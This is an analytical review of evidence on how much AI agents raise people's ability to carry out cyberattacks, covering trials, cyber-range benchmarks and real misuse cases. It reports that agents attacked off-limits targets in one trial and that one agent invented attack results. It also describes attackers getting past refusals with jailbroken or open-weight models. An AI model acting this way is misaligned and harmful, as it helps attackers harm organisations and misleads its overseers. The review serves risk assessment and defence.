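The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. With the agent, 65% of people got into the internal network, compared with 15% without it. The 95% interval for the difference is about 24 to 76 percentage points if the groups are treated as independent. The trial was a quarter of the size of RAND's, but an effect this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

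The agent mostly affected whether people got into the internal network, not how far they went afterwards. Participants who got in had findings on about eight machines or services each, with or without the agent. The highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI, and the best score with the agent was 135.

By itself, the agent scored higher than the average person using it but never got into the internal network. It spent its time on an external application that was no longer giving it further access. One participant whose agent was stuck on the same application told it to work on something else, and they got in. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents together can make progress that neither easily makes alone. This is plausible, but the agent ran alone only once. Seven of the 20 people with the agent didn't get in either, so one failure is weak evidence of how often the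 agent would fail without a person.

The participants' judgement did matter in some cases. When one participant's agent reported that it had exhausted its options, the participant had it continue, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. Park and Gleason's agent also gave up too early.

The agent's users had less control over what it did. They and their agents took 505 actions against off-limits targets, compared with 8 in the other group, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. A criminal wouldn't be bound by such limits, but an agent that attacks unintended targets could still draw attention to a break-in. The study did not measure how likely defenders were to notice.

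Agent users' reports contained more mistakes in total, but not at a much higher rate. The experts rejected 25.5% of agent users' findings and, based on the published averages, about 19% of the findings from participants without the agent.

The study shows how much a capable agent can add for people who already know the field. Despite their experience, 17 of the 20 people without AI failed to get into the internal network. The study doesn't measure uplift for novices, because only one person in each group was in the lowest of the four experience levels, and even that level required some practical work on penetration testing.

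No one can say exactly why the effect was so much larger than in RAND's trial. The participants were more skilled, the model was newer, and instead of a chatbot they had an agent that could carry out steps itself. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that would seldom refuse to help with authorised testing. The switch to agents was probably important, since Sperisen and colleagues later found that agents could solve all of RAND's challenges.

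### Does AI level skill?

When AI helps weak performers more than strong ones, the gap between them narrows, which is often called skill-levelling. The consultants who did the shoe tasks with GPT-4 are a well-known example. RAND suggests that the larger gain among its novices may be another example.

Data from the training company Hack The Box seem to point the other way. In November 2025 it held NeuroGrid, a hacking competition with 36 challenges over about three days. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams and reports that the best teams gained the most speed.

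| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human teams | AI teams' speed advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. But the headline doesn't reflect the number of challenges solved. The AI teams' advantage on that measure was largest when all teams were included and smallest among the top teams, which suggests that AI narrowed the skill gap.

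We can't infer much from either pattern about the effect of giving AI to a particular team, because teams chose which condition to be in. The human-only competition was a separate event, as shown in *Neurogrid CTF*, a write-up by one of its entrants, diemoeve. People who enter an AI hacking contest with their own agent are unlikely to be typical beginners. Some of them also did very little of the hacking. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth in the AI event without solving any challenge by hand, only starting the agents and prompting them to continue when they stopped. Results from entrants like this compare agents with people rather than measuring how much AI helps a person.

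The company also grouped teams by final rank rather than experience, which means a beginner with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5% and count as elite. That group would contain only about six AI teams, so a few fast ones could account for the 312%.

The 3.2 figure should also be read with caution. Only 46% of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved any, compared with 73% of the AI teams, so some of the gap may come from people who tried briefly and left. Among teams that solved at least one, the rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Hack The Box also averaged the ratios from individual challenges, so a challenge that hardly any human-only team solved can raise the average a lot. The company sells security training, and its report recommends spending more on training.

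A deeper problem is that skill-levelling depends on the task's difficulty and on how researchers measure the gain. Suppose a model helps everyone equally by tripling their odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Invented figures | Novice, without → with AI | Gain | Technical person, without → with AI | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy attack | 25% → 50% | +25 points | 90% → 96% | +6 points |
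| Medium attack | 4% → 11% | +7 points | 50% → 75% | +25 points |
| Hard attack | 0.1% → 0.3% | +0.2 points | 1% → 3% | +2 points |

The novice gains much more on the easy attack because the technical person was already likely to succeed. The technical person gains more on the medium attack, and neither gains much on the hard one. RAND's results resemble the top and bottom rows of this table, so they could have come from a model that helped both tiers equally. A chain of medium difficulty might have shown technical participants gaining the most.

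Measured as a ratio, the novice benefits more from AI on the medium attack. The novice's chance of success is 2.75 times higher with AI and the technical person's only 1.5 times higher, even though the technical person gained more percentage points. When everyone's odds rise by the same factor, the ratio of the new chance to the old is always larger for the group that started lower. Hack The Box reports ratios, so the smaller AI advantage it found among top teams doesn't establish that AI helped weaker teams more.

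For misuse, the number of additional people who can finish an attack matters more than whether the gap between groups narrows. That number depends on how many people are at each skill level and how many of them would try, and none of these studies measured either.

Skill at using AI also matters. Tang and colleagues followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition, all of whom could use an AI assistant. Among people with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with little of either solved at most one challenge. The highest scorers generally had both. Fully autonomous agents did better than most of the teams, and the best agent would have come second, which suggests that the way people used the models often held them back.

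The researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so the "AI experts" also had practice at security challenges. The results therefore don't show that skill with AI can make up for a lack of security knowledge. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

### Choices that decide the result

Two well-run trials of the same model could reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps novices, because the answer depends heavily on the design.

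Researchers can't recruit actual criminals for these trials, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers. Paskov and colleagues point out that these people have different motives and incentives from real attackers. A volunteer may give up on a frustrating task when a criminal hoping for a large payment would persist. If part of AI's onboarding uplift comes from keeping people motivated, AI might help the criminal less. The word "novice" can also mean either someone who has never used a command line or a programmer new to security. RAND's technical participants would be novices by some definitions, and moving them into the novice tier would lower that tier's average gain on the easiest chain.

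A trial's time limit can make uplift look larger or smaller. If a task takes a novice 20 hours alone and 7 hours with AI, novices in an eight-hour trial would finish it only with AI. In a week-long trial, both groups would finish, and the only difference would be speed. Eight hours is practical for a laboratory, but many real attackers can take weeks. More time also lets people learn to use the model, which could increase uplift on tasks too hard to finish in a day.

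Training in using AI matters for the same reason. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Some studies therefore give participants an introduction or record their experience beforehand. Training doesn't always help, however, as the consultants' results on the business case showed. Another expert thought people often fail to distinguish how well users do with a model today from how well they will do after a few more years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know both, but a trial measures only how well users do today.

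What a trial measures depends on which tools the control group may use. To measure marginal uplift, researchers must let the control group search the web, but its members may then come across AI answers or open a chatbot. The experts expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where control groups usually can't get the drug. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and benefited as much as everyone else, a true gain of 18 points would appear as about 14. Researchers can reduce this distortion by supplying restricted laptops, blocking websites, or letting people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

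The baseline also changes as AI becomes part of ordinary tools. Comparing each new model with the previous one could make every step look small even if the total change since 2022 is very large. Comparing each model with having no AI avoids this problem, but no longer reflects what a real attacker would do without the new model. A trial could make both comparisons with three groups, but it would need more people.

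Models can also change during a trial. An expert working on a cybersecurity study said that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Participants in different months may therefore have used effectively different tools. RAND's trial ran for several months and included several models, so its overall figures are averages across models that may have differed a lot in how much they helped.

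A trial tests only the routes to harm that its designers included. One expert warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. RAND tested three attack chains on practice systems, and none of its questions covered persuading a victim to pay or selling stolen data.

Researchers have to make all of these choices again for each new generation of models, and trials are slow. By the time RAND published its results, the newest models in its trial were about nine months old. Sperisen and colleagues could test newer agents on the same challenges for under $20 in model costs, but repeating the trial would have required recruiting another 157 people.

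## When an agent carries out the steps itself

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that an AI agent had solved every challenge from RAND's trial of people using chatbots, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved. The researchers ran the agent, Claude Code, with two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the model costs for the whole set were under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

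### What changed between the two studies

The models in the second study were about six months newer and could run commands themselves. A person using a chatbot has to copy each command across, read the result and explain what went wrong, and a beginner can make a mistake at any of those steps. RAND's own researchers, rather than recruited participants, also ran the agent. Because all three things changed at once, the re-run can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them run commands.

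The conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks is an inference from how little RAND's researchers had to contribute. RAND did not run a new randomised trial, so nobody without expertise used Claude Code. The inference is fairly strong, but the researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, which makes it easier to leave an agent running when it seems stuck. The trial by Yu and colleagues, in which the agent scored higher alone, suggests that a person can also hinder an agent.

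In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, so at least one attempt was easier than it would have been from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning that a break-in is easier to repeat when it has been only partly repaired.

The targets were passive. They contained flaws, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to throw them out.

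### From assistance to delegation

When a person only sets the goal, their result depends on whether they set the agent up correctly and whether the agent can do the job. Suppose a novice sets it up correctly 80% of the time and a technical person 95% of the time, and that the agent, once set up correctly, completes the attack 90% of the time.

| Invented figures | Alone | With a chatbot | Delegating to the agent |
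| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 2% | 4% | 72% |
| Technical person | 30% | 45% | 86% |

The chatbot raises the technical person's success rate by 15 percentage points and the novice's by 2. The agent raises the technical person's by 56 points and the novice's by 70. The novice gains this much only if the agent finishes the task often enough. If it finished 5% of the time, the novice would succeed 4% of the time by delegating, no better than with the chatbot.

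Tests of a model working alone predict uplift better as people do less of the work. For a task that an agent completes reliably, a novice's uplift is close to the agent's success rate. An expert gains less on any single attack but could still use agents to attack many more targets at once.

The person still has to supply several things:

- a working installation, an account and some money for the model
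- a target and a goal
- in many cases a way into the network, since several of the tests described below start the agent inside it
- a request that the model doesn't refuse
- enough supervision to restart a stalled agent, and to doubt it when it reports that nothing more is possible
- whatever comes after the break-in, such as selling data, collecting a ransom and avoiding arrest

Only some of these take technical skill. Sperisen and colleagues point out that chatbots can help people with the installation, which was probably the largest technical obstacle left in their test.

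### How far along a chain agents get

RAND's challenges were too easy to show where the agent would fail. The UK's AISI measures where agents fail with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a long sequence of attack steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and covers about 20 machines. Another, Cooling Tower, involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

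*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The researchers limited each model to a set number of tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. An operator can buy this kind of improvement without any technical skill. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

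The number of steps an agent completes can overstate its progress. The best run in that comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours the researchers estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

Models released that spring completed all the steps. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, one more than Anterola and colleagues report. If all 32 steps in The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, an agent would need about 98.4% reliability at each step, counting retries, to finish 60% of the time. With 95% reliability, it would finish only about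 one run in five. Small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long chain, which helps explain why models went so quickly from never finishing to finishing often.

Both ranges were small, undefended networks, and the agent began with access that an attacker would normally have to gain first. The designers had also planted a route in them. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route and much stronger security. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months building it.

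The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
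| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be remarkable on a network with no intended way through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, came out just a few months earlier, in July.

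Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits to the result. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the test provides little evidence about whether they can break in from outside. The range had automated security controls but no security team responding to them, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because the models may be capable of more than this range required.

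*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports less complete success on other tasks. The model's average success rate on end-to-end attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its results were again jagged on a separate set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

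### The ladder from a flaw to full control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests a single step of an attack, turning a known flaw into a working exploit, whereas a cyber range tests how far an agent gets through a network. *ExploitBench* uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, which gives some idea of how scarce the skill has been.

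The agent received a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it didn't have to find the flaws itself. It had up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. Chrome's normal defences for V8 stayed on, whereas the main ExploitGym tests had such defences switched off. A program checked for 16 achievements, which Lee and Brumley group into five levels. For each level, the table counts the flaws where the model reached that level in at least one of three tries.

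| Level reached, out of 41 flaws | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gained some control inside V8's walled-off memory | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the hardest achievement in the top level. GPT-5.5 did achieve it for one flaw when run in OpenAI's own scaffold. Cheng and colleagues give a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 of 41, because they include a second set of attempts in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up.

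Opus 4.7 got one level further than Kimi K2.6 on 12 flaws, but a pass-or-fail test would have given both a score of zero. The ladder also shows that in May 2026, most public models would have let a novice crash the browser engine but not turn the crash into control. Escaping the walled-off memory was still the hardest step for Mythos Preview, but it succeeded on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had got that far. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, four times as much as GPT-5.5.

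On ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120 of 898 cases, Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview. The 157 includes only cases where the model exploited the flaw it was supposed to use. In another 69 cases, it found a different way to run its own code and got the hidden string. The stricter count makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the total of 226 is probably more relevant to misuse.

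OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so by September 2026 the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement. Because Astra might have seen answers to the older flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws. Having seen answers therefore can't explain all of the improvement, though it may have helped Astra reach 100% on ExploitBench.

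### Targets that fight back

One objection to these results is that real companies have people and software looking for intruders. In a test with no active defenders, an agent can attract attention, repeat failed attempts and leave traces everywhere without consequence. AISI acknowledged in July that its ranges at that time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

Even mediocre defenders could make a large difference over a long attack. Suppose an agent finishes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody responds. If defenders had a 3% chance at each step of noticing the agent and shutting it out, it would finish about 23% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, that would fall to about 2%. These detection rates are invented, and a careful agent might keep the real ones low, but an agent tested without defenders has no reason to be careful.

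Few researchers have tested agents against defenders who respond. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents on both sides. The attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without a defender, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% against a defending agent. The most effective defender, which had full control over every machine in the network, cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines.

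Defence worked less well on a more complex company network. A defender running a leading model slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster, but it left the passwords unchanged and locked itself out. The attacker then took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

In a June follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers gave the defending agent 30 minutes to prepare before an attacker running Claude Opus 4.6 began. The attacker succeeded in all 10 runs on a company network and in none of the 10 on a military network, whichever of two models was defending.

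The difference in results between the networks may be due more to how they were built than to the defenders. With no defender, an earlier attacker had needed about 48 cumulative hours to take over the military network and 4 hours for the company one. The June attackers had about five and a half hours, so they might have failed on the military network even if nobody had resisted. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of approaches to try well before the end, but the June study had no undefended runs for comparison.

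Both studies come from a group led by Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models, and a co-author's company supplied the networks. More importantly, neither study used human defenders or an attacker stronger than Opus 4.6, which had failed to finish The Last Ones. Nobody has published a comparable test of the Astra models, so we don't know how much an active security team would reduce their perfect record on Zero Energy.

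The objection applies mainly to well-defended organisations. Many small ones have no security team on duty, so a test without active defenders is closer to reality for them. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

In July, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face, which shows that agents can also get into a real company's systems. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that safeguards limit such attacks more than any lack of ability does.

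Sceptics point out, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its public release caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about novices, whose attacks would more likely produce many modest thefts than one disaster. GPT-5.5 also came with filters, which the tests often leave out.

### Who can use the strongest models

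Companies now restrict most customers to part of what a model can do. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and sells them to the public with safeguards. Only vetted security professionals can get versions that refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a similar, earlier arrangement for an older model and reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates in their work.

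The public safeguards have improved but still let some requests through. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, so a persistent novice would face more than the model's own refusals.

These protections depend on the company controlling access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it or cut it off. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. AISI ran the open models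 on other companies' hosting services, so a user doesn't have to own powerful hardware.

In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that open-weight models were already good enough for ordinary hacking, but that attackers couldn't simply ask one to run a whole campaign. Within a month, the second claim looked out of date. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from their results that closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out complete, autonomous attacks on weakly defended networks. Kimi K3 did less well at writing exploits. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it couldn't reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench, but its safeguards didn't block any of the offensive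 work.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is closer to the leading models of mid-2026. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Cheng and colleagues had forecast that models like Mythos Preview would be widely accessible in 6 to 12 months, and for network attacks the early end of that forecast now looks about right.

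| What the agent can do in tests | Who could use such a model in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Solve RAND's challenges | Anyone, through public agents available since early in the year |
| Complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network | Anyone who can run an open-weight model; users of public closed models face safeguards |
| Match Claude Mythos 5 on better-secured ranges | Anyone who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro |
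| Solve Zero Energy reliably | Vetted users of the Astra models; the public gets them with safeguards |

The baseline for marginal uplift should now include open-weight agents. A novice attacking a small, neglected network may gain little by getting past Astra's safeguards instead of downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. Astra's advantage would be much larger against a hardened network, where no open-weight model has matched it. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one could match it there in the first half of 2027.

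## What low-skilled attackers have done with AI

By late 2026, researchers had tested AI agents in the laboratory and had also recovered detailed records of how real attackers used them. In some cases, a person with little apparent skill gave short instructions and an agent broke into companies. It is much less clear how common such attacks are, or whether the attackers make much money.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

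The largest published set of cases comes from Anthropic and covers misuse of its own model, Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to sort the person's activity into the techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, and it records 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

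They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these parts rather than multiplying them so that an account could still get a meaningful score with one part missing. For example, someone who had built working malware but hadn't yet used it on anybody would still register. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but a high-risk account could belong to someone who was missing a step and couldn't finish an attack. The researchers say the scores don't predict success.

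The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most accounts were low risk in the first period and medium risk in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Better models may also explain some of it, because the model's contribution is part of the score. A person who made the same requests in both periods could have scored higher in the second because Claude had become more helpful.

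What attackers used Claude for also changed slightly. Its use for finding accounts inside a network they had already entered rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Over the whole year, 560 people used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement" (getting from one machine to others on the same network). Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone.

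### What a count of techniques measures

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least-skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic says the gap is narrow because AI can now do highly technical work for a person.

This may be true, but the count is poor evidence for it, because it measures what people used Claude for, not what they were able to do. An expert may do familiar steps by hand and ask for help with a few difficult ones, while a beginner asks for help with everything, so the two could have similar counts despite a huge difference in ability. The count also doesn't measure quality, so a crude script and a program that evades a company's defences can both count as malware development.

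The way the researchers chose accounts probably also narrowed the gap. A beginner who asked a few confused questions and gave up would have left too little detail to include. The beginners who remained had done enough to fill a record, and would tend to have used more techniques.

Other results in the study suggest that the number of techniques is a poor measure of the threat an attacker poses. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. One state-sponsored spying operation got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Because the count doesn't separate a government's hackers from low-risk users, the comparison of 16 techniques with 20 can't show that novices have nearly caught up with experts.

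Guru and colleagues observe that more people of low or moderate skill were using Claude for live operations in the second half of the year. In their view, the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest in having built a scaffold that let the model link the stages of an attack by itself.

### What changed by September

That advantage did not last long. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described public frameworks that give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding. By then, a good scaffold was a weaker sign of an attacker's engineering skill than it had been in June.

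The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, and people mainly chose targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The June study found that most people used Claude for preparation. This difference doesn't establish a trend, because the June study covered hundreds of accounts, while Anthropic picked the September cases as the most notable and novel.

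Anthropic gives one trend the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases support this claim better for small groups than for beginners. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates studying computing and communications engineering, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The activist also had their own scanning tool, written in a programming language that few beginners use. In both cases, skilled or half-skilled people seem to have done the work of a much larger team.

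The report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. These judgements have no measured baseline, because nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

### Fourteen companies

OALABS Research, a group that analyses malicious software, describes a better example of a low-skilled attacker in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the group and was using it to launch further attacks. Before cleaning the server, the friend copied the attacker's working directory, which held logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions, mostly with Claude Code and some with OpenAI's Codex.

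The logs record break-ins at 14 or more companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports the researchers' finding that the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the exploits, checked that it had got in and collected the data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack.

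Unlike the re-run of RAND's challenges, in which RAND's own researchers operated the agent, this case involved real targets and an operator who was apparently an amateur. He carelessly had the agent edit a CV that gave his full name, education and location, and he later confirmed his home internet address to it. OALABS believes he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

His carelessness doesn't prove that he lacked technical skill, since competent hackers also get caught through silly mistakes. The 14 successes also don't give a success rate without the number of companies where the agent failed. But for the companies it did get into, the logs record who did what, a detail most incident reports lack.

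The models' safeguards did little to stop him. In over 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged a policy violation nine times and Codex once, and he got past most of these. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The agents wrote exploits, which legitimate security testers also need, but were better at detecting misuse when he asked about selling the data, which a tester has no reason to do. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion, selling the data or the access, and stealing funds directly.

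The logs contain no evidence that he made any money, but he could have found a buyer through a messaging app without involving the agent. Still, he asked for basic business advice after the break-ins, which suggests that he had no buyer waiting.

### A campaign against European institutions

SOCRadar, which sells information about cyber threats, reconstructed a similar campaign in November 2026. Its first report, *BabidiGhost: An AI-Augmented Cybercrime Operation*, covers nine days of work by a French-speaking attacker who had left his files open to the internet. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026), he gave 1,801 plain-language instructions to an agent whose refusals someone had largely removed. The model refused 41 of 5,779 requests. He sometimes couldn't find the files the agent had produced for him.

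He had more than 50 targets, mainly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and they included banks, insurers, payment companies and local governments. SOCRadar examined 14 of them closely:

| Outcome | Targets |
| --- | --- |
| Breached | 2 |
| Partly breached | 3 |
| Resisted | 4 |
| Scouted but not attacked further | 5 |

The agent stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls, but it didn't get into any of the banks it targeted. It found 49 of their internet addresses but couldn't reach the systems behind them, because the banks took the ordinary precaution of accepting connections only from approved locations. Eleven of its scripts for guessing login codes, another ordinary precaution, also failed.

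The organisations that the agent did breach had security weaknesses. The insurer ran a data dashboard with a flaw that had been public since 2023, and a weak administrator password protected the town halls' files. Working exploits for the flaw were already freely available, so a script kiddie could have attacked the insurer without AI. The agent probably helped more with the rest of the work, such as noticing that the insurer had the flaw, adapting to what it found inside and extracting the database.

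The attacker also relied on someone else's expertise. In September, SOCRadar had already linked the same agent, model and method of removing refusals to a more skilled operator.

A week after its first report, SOCRadar published an analysis of a second server, which showed that the campaign was far bigger. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that the agent took over 1,093 dashboard servers. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) adds that it had targeted 19,979, a success rate of about 5.5%. The agent's recorded model costs for the whole operation were about $27, or 2.5 cents per server taken over, so a criminal could afford such a low success rate.

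The attacker was still giving instructions on 25 November, although the first report had suggested that the operation ended on 14 November, when he lost access to the model. SOCRadar also changed its description of him from low-skilled to "low-to-moderate" skill. The second server revealed eleven campaigns and a network of at least 15 rented machines, which is a lot for a complete beginner to manage, even with an agent's help.

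The agent also invented results at least once, so SOCRadar counts only the damage for which it has other evidence. The attacker may not have been able to tell the invented results from real ones.

### Turning access into money

These two attackers got further into other people's systems than almost anyone in RAND's trial did in its harder challenges. Neither is known to have made much money from the break-ins. Someone who has stolen a database still has to work out what it's worth, find a buyer or frighten the victim into paying, receive the money and avoid arrest. Most of this depends on other people, so an agent that is excellent at breaking into networks may not help much with it.

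| Attacker | What they got into | What is known about money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man in the OALABS logs | At least 14 companies | No evidence of any |
| BabidiGhost | 1,093 dashboard servers, an insurer and several public bodies | At least seven payment cards captured |
| Lone operator found by Trend Micro | One company and 29 website administrator accounts | One cryptocurrency wallet emptied |
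| Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report | Hotel booking and financial technology platforms | Sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report | Software companies and, through them, their customers | Extortion, sale of data and a shop for stolen cards |

BabidiGhost did try to complete the last mile himself. His agent helped deliver 7,647 emails demanding payment of a fake Belgian tax fine, and he used stolen insurance records to make other messages more convincing. SOCRadar confirmed seven cards, but he may have obtained more and may also have sold data. After finding a lone operator's files in May 2026, the security company Trend Micro similarly concluded that AI increases the scale of such operations without guaranteeing large successes.

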